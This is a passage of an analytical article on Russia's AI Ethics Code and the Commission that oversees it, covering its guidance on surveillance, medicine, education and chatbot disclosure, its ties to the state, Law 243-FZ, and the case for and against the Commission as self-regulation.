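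Neznamov edited the book, with Krainov as scientific editor. It lists 32 contributors, including lawyers, doctors, psychologists, philosophers and a deputy chairman of a city court. Five of the contributors work at Sberbank's Human-Centered AI Center. Global Digital Forum gives a figure of more than 90 experts, which may include the people quoted in the book.

The book's introduction says it "does not seek to provide definitive answers", but some of its answers are definite. Its answer to whether AI will cause mass job losses is an unqualified no, although the evidence it presents includes an International Monetary Fund study estimating that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and reduce demand for half of those. Someone who reads only the answers will be more certain than the research justifies.

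### Surveillance, crime prediction and social rating

Three of the White Paper's answers concern what states do, or might do, to their citizens. The White Paper says that using AI for mass video surveillance is ethical if it serves public safety, respects human rights and follows the law. Where no law exists, it says the use is ethical if citizens are warned beforehand. It also says the authorities should explain the system's aims and regularly evaluate its effect on citizens' rights. The answer sets no limit on how long the authorities may keep footage or whom they may search for, and it does not call for independent approval.

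The same answer cites UNESCO's Recommendation, under which AI systems should not be used for mass surveillance. Neznamov does not explain how this fits with a verdict that permits it. The answer also does not discuss abuses in Russia. Its main Russian evidence is a statement by Sergey Sobyanin, the mayor of Moscow, who dismisses sceptics and reports that 7,713 people on the federal wanted list have been detained in the metro and the city. One supporting argument is that street cameras generally do not process biometric data unless someone establishes identities. But a system that finds wanted people has to establish identities, so the argument is little reassurance about Moscow.

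The White Paper similarly considers using AI to predict crime ethical "only in cases provided for by law" and with respect for human rights. Its recommendations include a right of appeal, safeguards against discrimination and human verification of the system's decisions. It also describes the Interior Ministry's plans for two systems in 2025: Clone, to detect forged video, and Conjuncture, to predict "negative events and emergencies" and simulate responses. The quoted phrase could cover a flood or a street protest. The White Paper does not assess whether either system meets its recommendations.

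The White Paper is much more demanding about social rating, in which an authority scores citizens' behaviour and grants or withholds services accordingly. It calls the practice "extremely debatable" and recommends several rounds of public discussion, including human-rights defenders, before it is introduced. It also says that citizens should be able to see and challenge their scores, and that independent auditors should check the system regularly. Andrey Svintsov, a deputy chairman of a State Duma committee, says in the book that such systems would be unacceptable in modern Russia. The contributors were therefore not challenging an existing government policy with these conditions.

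That answer's account of China also calls for caution, because it describes a system that covers more than a billion people and uses 160,000 parameters, while Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, quoted on the next page, says the system is still being tested.

The advice on surveillance and crime prediction is unlikely to conflict openly with state practice, because both answers make legality the first condition and the state writes the law. The second condition, respect for human rights, could produce a conflict only if someone applied it to a particular Russian system, which the White Paper does not do.

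### Medicine and education

The Alliance's code for medicine and healthcare was signed at a ceremony on 25 April 2025, by which time the Health Ministry had its own code. GxP News' *The Russian Ministry of Health has created a Code of Ethics* (2024) reports that the ministry's principles included limited autonomy for AI systems, patient safety and data confidentiality. Developers of medical AI thus had two sets of ethical rules, issued within about five months of each other.

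The two bodies are now merging them. They presented a first draft on 26 June 2026, which AI Alliance's *At the conference “Ethics of Scientific Research and Global Social Transformations”* (2026) summarises. Under the draft, doctors keep the leading role in clinical decisions, patients are told when AI is in use, and developers assess the ethical impact of their systems. The draft also covers health data, medical education and research. Medical universities, a military medical academy and an association of financial technology firms helped to prepare it, and patient associations were invited to comment afterwards. According to AI Alliance's *Code of Ethics in the field of AI in medicine and healthcare*, a final version was due in August 2026, but neither body appears to have announced one. It is also unclear whether the 30 signatories of the 2025 code will have to sign again.

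The education group's draft code, published by AI Alliance Russia in November 2025, has eight principles and 16 recommendations. It says a school or university should adopt an AI product only after expert review and a trial, and should not adopt it if nobody can assess the risks objectively. This is stricter than the main Code, which only encourages risk assessment. The draft also advises against letting AI make critical decisions about staff or about a student's right to education. It recommends that an expert check any teaching material a large language model generates, and that teachers assess how students work as well as what they hand in.

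Other parts of the draft are more permissive. A school may use AI to confirm attendance from photographs of faces or to detect emotion and tension in speech if everyone concerned gives informed, voluntary consent. The draft does not explain how a pupil could refuse when the rest of the class has agreed. It asks developers to protect the native language, Russian history and national traditions from distortion, and to prefer data in the languages of the peoples of Russia where possible. It also says institutions should monitor the results of any system they adopt, and suggests an "ethical traffic light" as one format. The Commission plans to revise the code at least once a year, but no final version appears to be public.

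### Justice, journalism and AI agents

The groups on justice and journalism do not appear to have published separate documents, but the White Paper says that AI could decide a small category of cases on its own where the law allows, and that it should only assist the judge in others. The small category covers cases in which the court does not need to assess anyone's state of mind, such as undisputed court orders and small claims. Elena Avakyan, who heads the justice group, goes further and says that in simplified proceedings AI "not only can, but must replace judges". Russian courts have been more cautious. In a pilot project in the Belgorod region, magistrates used AI to prepare tax orders, not to decide cases.

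The Commission also does not seem to have issued guidance on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026), a July interview, the chairman of the Alliance's supervisory board describes its approach as "controlled autonomy". Russian exhibitors were already showing GigaNetwork, a platform on which different companies' agents negotiate directly with one another, so the guidance is behind the products.

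### The declarations

The declaration on responsible generative AI, dated 13 March 2024, covers models that produce text, images, sound and video. ITMO University, a signatory, reports that the declaration followed a series of presidential orders issued after the AI Journey conference of November 2023. Sber, Yandex, MTS AI and six universities and research institutes were the first to adopt it. AI Alliance's *Declaration on responsible use of generative AI* now lists ten signatories, far fewer than the main Code has.

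According to MTS AI, the signatories commit to safety, transparency, ethical treatment of sensitive topics, action against abuse and unreliable information, and educating users about what the models can and cannot do. Vladimir Vasilyev, ITMO's rector, said that such recommendations let developers consider the pitfalls in advance "instead of trying to fix mistakes with bans after the fact".

The export declaration also has ten signatories. The Alliance drew it up with the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control, the state agency that oversees exports of sensitive technology. The *Declaration on responsible export of AI technologies and software based on them* sets out principles for companies that sell civilian AI abroad. Alliance members were pushing for easier exports at about the same time, in the spring of 2024, so the declaration may have been partly meant to reassure the regulator.

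The Alliance's December 2024 guidelines for general-purpose robots cover safety, privacy, workers' interests and responsibility for a robot's actions. Five of the first six signatories had helped write them, according to AI Alliance (2024).

### The annual forums

The Alliance has held further forums on AI ethics since the 2021 signing forum. The autumn 2023 forum, themed "Generation GPT. Red Lines", included the first AI ethics awards. The fourth, in October 2024, included the second awards ceremony and a signing by 16 organisations. AI Alliance lists T-Bank and RUDN, a Moscow university, among the Russian signatories. The forums serve as both publicity and recruitment, but their discussions also supplied questions for the White Paper. The Commission's list of past events does not include a fifth forum.

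### Must a user be told that they are dealing with an AI?

Suppose Sosna adds a chatbot that interviews job applicants. Clause 2.5 of the Code encourages Sosna to tell applicants that they are talking to an AI, because a job interview affects their rights or a critical area of their lives, and to let them end the conversation. The Commission's published answer on disclosure in general is that it is desirable but "should not be applied universally", since it may be unjustified or the use of AI may already be obvious.

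Under the White Paper, which has the fullest advice, Sosna should not claim that the chatbot is human, should give applicants a way to ask, and should answer honestly if they do. Vladislav Arkhipov, a member of the Commission, specifically mentions hiring as a case in which people should know they are dealing with AI. The generative AI declaration adds a commitment to transparency if Sosna signs it and its chatbot uses a generative model. All four documents support disclosure, so Sosna could safely start each interview with a notice that the applicant is talking to a chatbot.

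Sosna could also do much less and still follow the letter of the advice. The White Paper asks for disclosure that is "explicit, clear and obvious", but the places it suggests include the user agreement, the privacy policy and an FAQ page. Few applicants would look there, so most could still believe they were talking to a recruiter.

A clinic with a chatbot that books urgent appointments would find the guidance harder to apply, because it could cite the White Paper for either disclosing the AI or not drawing attention to it. Health is a critical area of life, and only 35% of respondents in the Sberbank survey would trust AI to improve their health. Neznamov concludes that disclosure should be "an integral part" of ethical use wherever trust is lowest. Yet the same answer lists medical appointments among the cases where drawing attention to AI may be undesirable, because patients might distrust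 the service and lose its benefits.

Other countries have firmer rules. The White Paper notes that the European Union's AI Act requires chatbots to notify users. Russia's Law 243-FZ now also contains labelling duties. The Commission could make its advice just as clear by requiring a notice at the start of any conversation about health, work, credit or legal rights, but not for maps or smart speakers.

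## State ties and the test of self-regulation

On its website, the Commission invites organisations to join "the country's largest institute for self-regulation in the field of AI". Self-regulation means that an industry writes, monitors and enforces rules for its own members. Five questions help to test the Commission's claim: who writes the rules, who runs the Commission, who checks conduct, what happens after a breach, and whether the Commission can act against the state's wishes.

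### Rules, management, checks and penalties

The Alliance drafted the Code with government bodies after the President asked for one, and working groups made up largely of signatories' staff have written the later guidance. On the day of the signing, TASS reported that the Code would become part of the federal AI project and the national strategy for the information society. It is unusual for an industry's private rules to be included in state plans.

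Industry also runs the Commission, and Sberbank has far more influence in it than any other company. Sberbank employs both the chairman, Andrey Neznamov, and the executive secretary, Sofia Fokina, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Advisory Council*. Sberbank's first deputy chairman, Alexander Vedyakhin, chairs the supervisory board of the Alliance, which provides the Commission's secretariat. Signatories elect the Commission's members, so Sberbank cannot appoint them itself, but its staff hold the posts closest to the daily work.

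The Commission does much worse on checking conduct. A six-person group is assigned to this, but the Commission has no right to inspect anyone's systems and has published no assessment. It is no stronger on penalties. AI Alliance Russia's text of the Code contains no sanctions, and only the Commission's 2022 rules provide for removal from the register. No removal for a breach is publicly known.

### What Russian law expects of a self-regulatory organisation

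The Commission is not a self-regulatory organisation under Russian law. Federal Law 315-FZ of 2007 sets general requirements for such organisations, which are common in fields like construction and property valuation.

| | Organisation under Law 315-FZ | The Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Status | non-profit organisation in a state register | body set up under the Code, with the Alliance as secretariat |
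| Members | at least 25 businesses or 100 professionals from one field | almost 1,300 organisations of any kind |
| Checks | scheduled inspection at least once every three years, and extra ones after complaints | requests for information |
| Penalties | orders to correct a breach, warnings, fines, expulsion | removal from the register |
| Complaints | disciplinary body must invite the complainant to its hearing | reply to a website form |
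| Compensation | insurance or a compensation fund | none |
| Independent members | at least a third of the governing board | no quota |

A job applicant rejected by Sosna's ranking software could complain to the Commission, which promises only an answer. If Sosna belonged to a self-regulatory organisation with a rule against discriminatory software, the applicant's complaint could trigger an inspection, and she could attend the hearing.

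Under the formal model, though, members pay for the inspections and the fund, so a planetarium or a sole trader would have little reason to join. The Alliance could not have recruited so many signatories so quickly if it had asked as much of them.

### Ties to the state

The state controls three of the Alliance's six founders through ownership. It owns just over half of Sberbank and all of the Russian Direct Investment Fund, and it controls Gazprom Neft through Gazprom. Companies in and around the Gazprom group took voting control of a fourth founder, VK, in December 2021, soon after the signing. The other two, Yandex and MTS, have private owners.

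Government bodies also take part directly. Some have signed the Code, as Global Digital Forum notes. Sergey Astakhov of the government's Analytical Center attends the Commission as an observer. He also belongs to the working group on best practices, where AI Alliance Russia lists his affiliation as the National Center for AI Development, part of the Analytical Center.

Senior officials have publicly supported the Code from the start. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko attended the first signing and a later one at AI Journey. In December 2021 the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said "we have created a national code of ethics", according to TASS's *Lavrov noted Russia's success in promoting AI ethics at UNESCO*. Chernyshenko was still citing the Code on 14 September 2026, in a lecture at the International Youth Festival. According to the state broadcaster RT (2026), he said that a human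 must remain responsible for decisions based on an AI system's recommendations, which paraphrases clause 3.2.

A headline on the Commission's website about a meeting at the Foreign Ministry is weaker evidence, because the meeting may have involved a different body. The headline refers to a "Committee on AI Ethics", and Lavrov's 2021 speech mentions a committee of that name, headed by Alexander Kuleshov, which advises Russia's UNESCO commission. The headline is undated, but its place in the list suggests late 2025 or early 2026.

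None of this gives the government a formal veto. The Code reserves no seat on the Commission for an official and does not require the Commission to clear recommendations with a ministry. But the Commission's rules stop it from considering how state authorities apply the Code, and it does not appear ever to have publicly opposed a government policy. The White Paper's chapter on surveillance was an obvious opportunity to do so, but the chapter made legality the first condition of ethical use.

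The companies that lead the Commission also have reasons to avoid a quarrel with the state, which is their shareholder, customer or source of subsidy. In *The challenges of industry self-regulation of AI in emerging economies* (2023), Gleb Papyshev and Masaru Yarime, who did fieldwork in Russia in 2021–2022, list the "interwovenness" of the public and private sectors and the lack of civil liberties among the reasons self-regulation can go wrong there. The Commission could probably criticise a minor official practice, but it is hard to imagine it condemning Moscow's facial-recognition cameras.

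### The Advisory Council

A newer body, the AI Ethics Advisory Council, involves religious organisations. The Alliance gives no founding date for it, but the website's news list places its creation after a signing on 17 September 2025, and it existed by April 2026.

The Council has 30 members, and 23 come from the Commission (all its members except Astakhov, plus Fokina). The other seven represent religious organisations or work for them. Five are Orthodox, including three clergymen and Vakhtang Kipshidze, a deputy head of the church department that deals with society and the media. Mufti Albir Karganov and Rabbi Aaron Gurevich are the only Muslim and Jewish members. There is no Buddhist, although Russian officials usually count Buddhism among the country's traditional religions.

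AI Alliance says the Council exists "to ensure harmony between progress and the spiritual foundations of society". Members of the public can send it moral questions about technology. Its web page has a documents section but doesn't describe any documents, and none of the Council's decisions appear to be public. It is unclear what powers the Council has or whether it votes. If it does, the Commission's people could outvote the religious members by more than three to one.

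The Council widens the range of views by including clergy, whom the Commission lacks. But some of the new members also have state ties. Gurevich, for example, sits on public councils attached to the interior and defence ministries and the prison service. The Alliance has still not added anyone from a consumer or human-rights group.

### Law 243-FZ

Law 243-FZ affects the Code directly, because the Code applies only where legislation does not. The State Duma passed the law in its second and third readings on 8 July 2026. The President signed it, and the official portal published it on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

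The law has 13 articles and covers only large foundation models, which are general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) lists YandexGPT and Sber's GigaChat as Russian examples. The law's three main objectives are state support for research, safety together with technological independence, and competitiveness abroad, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

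Most of the law's benefits go to two categories of model. A Russian company must carry out every stage of a "sovereign" model's development itself and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A "national" model can use foreign components if they have an open-source licence, so a company could build one on a Chinese model such as Qwen. Both need a developer under Russian control and Russian-owned data centres inside the country. Their developers can receive state support and access to government data, and the government can reserve certain uses, such as state information systems, for these models.

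As a condition of their status, sovereign and national models must also comply with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", a requirement separate from the three objectives. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the aim was "to give Russian AI its own color". The Code also asks actors to take moral and spiritual values into account, but it leaves the judgement to them. For sovereign and national models, the government will set the procedure for checking compliance, which it has yet to decide.

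The status could also tie the Commission's leading companies more closely to the government, since officials will decide who qualifies. Sber and Yandex are obvious candidates because both develop large models.

Earlier drafts went much further, covering the whole AI market, banning some cross-border systems, dividing liability between developers and users, and creating a category of "trusted" models. By June the drafters had also dropped compulsory labelling, and www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that they had left liability and several other disputed subjects to later regulations.

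AI companies had an obvious interest in these cuts, but the available accounts do not show that the companies' objections caused them. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the cuts to the presidential council on civil legislation, whose experts said that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright.

### What the law leaves to the Code

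Law-firm summaries of Law 243-FZ do not mention the Code, the Commission or any provision on self-regulation. The law seems to give the Commission no statutory role. The law's effect on the Code's scope has to be worked out separately for each subject.

| Subject | What Law 243-FZ settles | What remains for the Code |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made images, audio and video | model owners and large platforms must let users add a label | whether a user ought to add one |
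| Conversations with AI | nothing | telling people and letting them leave (2.5) |
| Rights to what a model produces | providers must tell users who owns them | little |
| Security and documentation | duties for developers of sovereign and national models | all other developers (2.7, 6.1) |
| Moral and spiritual values | a check on sovereign and national models | all other systems (1.1) |
| Discrimination and risk assessment | nothing specific | all systems (1.4, 1.5) |
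| Responsibility for mistakes | no detailed division | sorting out roles (3.2), within existing civil law |

The labelling duty requires a platform with more than 500,000 Russian users a day to offer a label, but the person who posts a synthetic video can leave it off. The duty does not cover text, so if Sosna's interview chatbot communicates only in text, the law does not require Sosna to tell applicants that they are talking to a machine.

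Sosna's ranking software probably falls outside the law. Denuo notes that the law does not cover narrow models, computer vision or recommendation systems, and these include many of the systems that decide what people see or whether they get a loan. Even if Sosna adapted a large model and so became its developer, the specific duties would apply only if the model were sovereign or national, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026).

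The law's general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, but its rules on labelling, copyright, user notices and developers' duties start on 1 March 2027. Because the Code excludes only what legislation "currently" regulates, its scope has barely narrowed so far. According to sl.legal, the authorities have not set any penalties for breaking the law.

A stricter law could take over much more of the Code's role. Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the Duma, called the July text a framework and said deputies must return to its main provisions by the end of the year (State Duma, 2026). In October a group of experts published a separate draft law on the safe use of AI. It would let people refuse to deal with AI in certain cases and require a human to review significant decisions, according to the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* (Bobrov, 2026). Those two rules would turn some of the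 Code's most useful advice into legal duties, but the draft has no official standing so far.

### Other soft law

The Commission also competes with other bodies that write voluntary rules. The Bank of Russia sent financial institutions its own code of AI ethics in July 2025. The bank's *Five principles for using AI* (2025) lists the code's principles as human-centricity, fairness, transparency, security and responsible risk management. The code advises institutions to tell clients when they are dealing with AI, let them refuse it, and regularly check the quality of their AI systems.

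Large banks began signing the Bank of Russia's code in August 2026, including VTB, which had already signed the Alliance's Code, according to NewsProm (2026). Both codes are formally voluntary, but the Bank of Russia licenses and inspects banks, so they are likely to take its advice more seriously than a letter from the Commission.

The other competitor comes from people close to Sberbank. On 27 November 2026, a Council on Generative Software Development presented a manifesto on AI agents at AI Journey. Kommersant's *На AI Journey подписали манифест о применении ИИ-агентов в разработке ПО* (2026) reports that the first to sign were digital minister Maksut Shadaev, the Council's members and its chairman, Kirill Menshov, who is a senior vice-president of Sberbank.

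The manifesto's seven values spell the Russian word for "human". A person sets the agent's goal, defines its powers, accepts the result and can stop the agent at any time. To join, an engineer need only apply the values. A company must also be ready to follow four principles, which cover the origin of software changes, the agent's powers, checks and security, and measurable results.

The manifesto covers only software development, so it fills only part of the gap in the Commission's guidance on agents. Still, Sberbank and the digital ministry produced rules on a pressing subject through another body. They evidently settle such questions outside the Commission as well, and perhaps turn to other bodies first.

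### The case for the Commission and the case against

Supporters of self-regulation emphasize its speed. An October 2026 article in Vedomosti&, a partner supplement to the business daily, says the Commission's soft law responds to new developments faster than legislation does. Valentin Malykh of MWS AI, part of MTS, a founder of the Alliance, said in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* that a leading new model appears every week, while a bill took about half a year to pass through the last Duma.

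The Commission's record partly supports this. Its transparency recommendations and the declaration on generative AI appeared in March 2024, more than two years before Law 243-FZ. But the Commission has been slow to address AI agents, and quick advice helps users only if companies follow it.

A related defence is flexibility. Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025), in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model*, find that most countries have chosen soft law, which avoids excessive administrative barriers. Papyshev and Yarime (2022) agree that Russia removed barriers for its companies, but they call unenforceable self-regulation a "regulatory gift" from the government to the industry. Their paper, *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence*, is based on 50 interviews with policymakers, company representatives and academics.

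According to one account, large technology companies saw a chance to escape oversight and got concrete measures removed from the policy. The government deliberately went along with this because it thought that putting local innovation ahead of consumer protection would benefit the public. The disagreement is therefore mainly about who should bear the risk while the industry grows.

This article is the most substantial independent research on the subject, but it examines Russia's whole approach to AI regulation rather than the Commission alone. It appeared in December 2022, about six months after the Commission was set up, so it cannot show how the Commission has behaved since.

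The Alliance presents the Code as a tool for dialogue between government, developers, scientists and society. The first three meet through the Commission, and a small company can join a working group alongside Yandex, but society is much less visibly represented. Papyshev and Yarime recommend more diverse participants and outside checks on regulators. The Commission could make the first change without a new law.

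The same remedy would help with Sberbank's dominance. The Alliance can reply that signatories re-elected Neznamov in 2024 and that all of them join "on equal terms". Equal votes are a safeguard, but it is weaker while the vote counts stay private.

The easiest criticism to verify is that the Code has no sanctions. Supporters can argue, as Andzhey Arshavsky of Gazprom Neft does, that compulsion would spoil the Code, and fewer organisations would probably have signed a binding text. But the Commission could publish its assessments without compelling anyone.

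Another gap is that the Code does not cover military uses. The European Union's AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, but the exclusion matters more in Russia because some signatories do both civil and military work. Rosatom, for instance, makes nuclear weapons as well as power stations. The Code does not expressly exclude civil police and security uses, but the Commission mostly cannot examine them because it is barred from examining state authorities.

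Papyshev and Yarime also warn of ethics washing, in which a company uses ethical promises to improve its image or avoid regulation without changing what it does. They say the Russian approach gives companies an opportunity to do this, but they do not show that signatories have done it. Arshavsky, who likened the signing to advertising, evidently saw reputation as part of the appeal. Publicity could still do some good if customers could hold a company to its promise. No independent study appears to have tested whether signatories treat users better than similar organisations that never signed.
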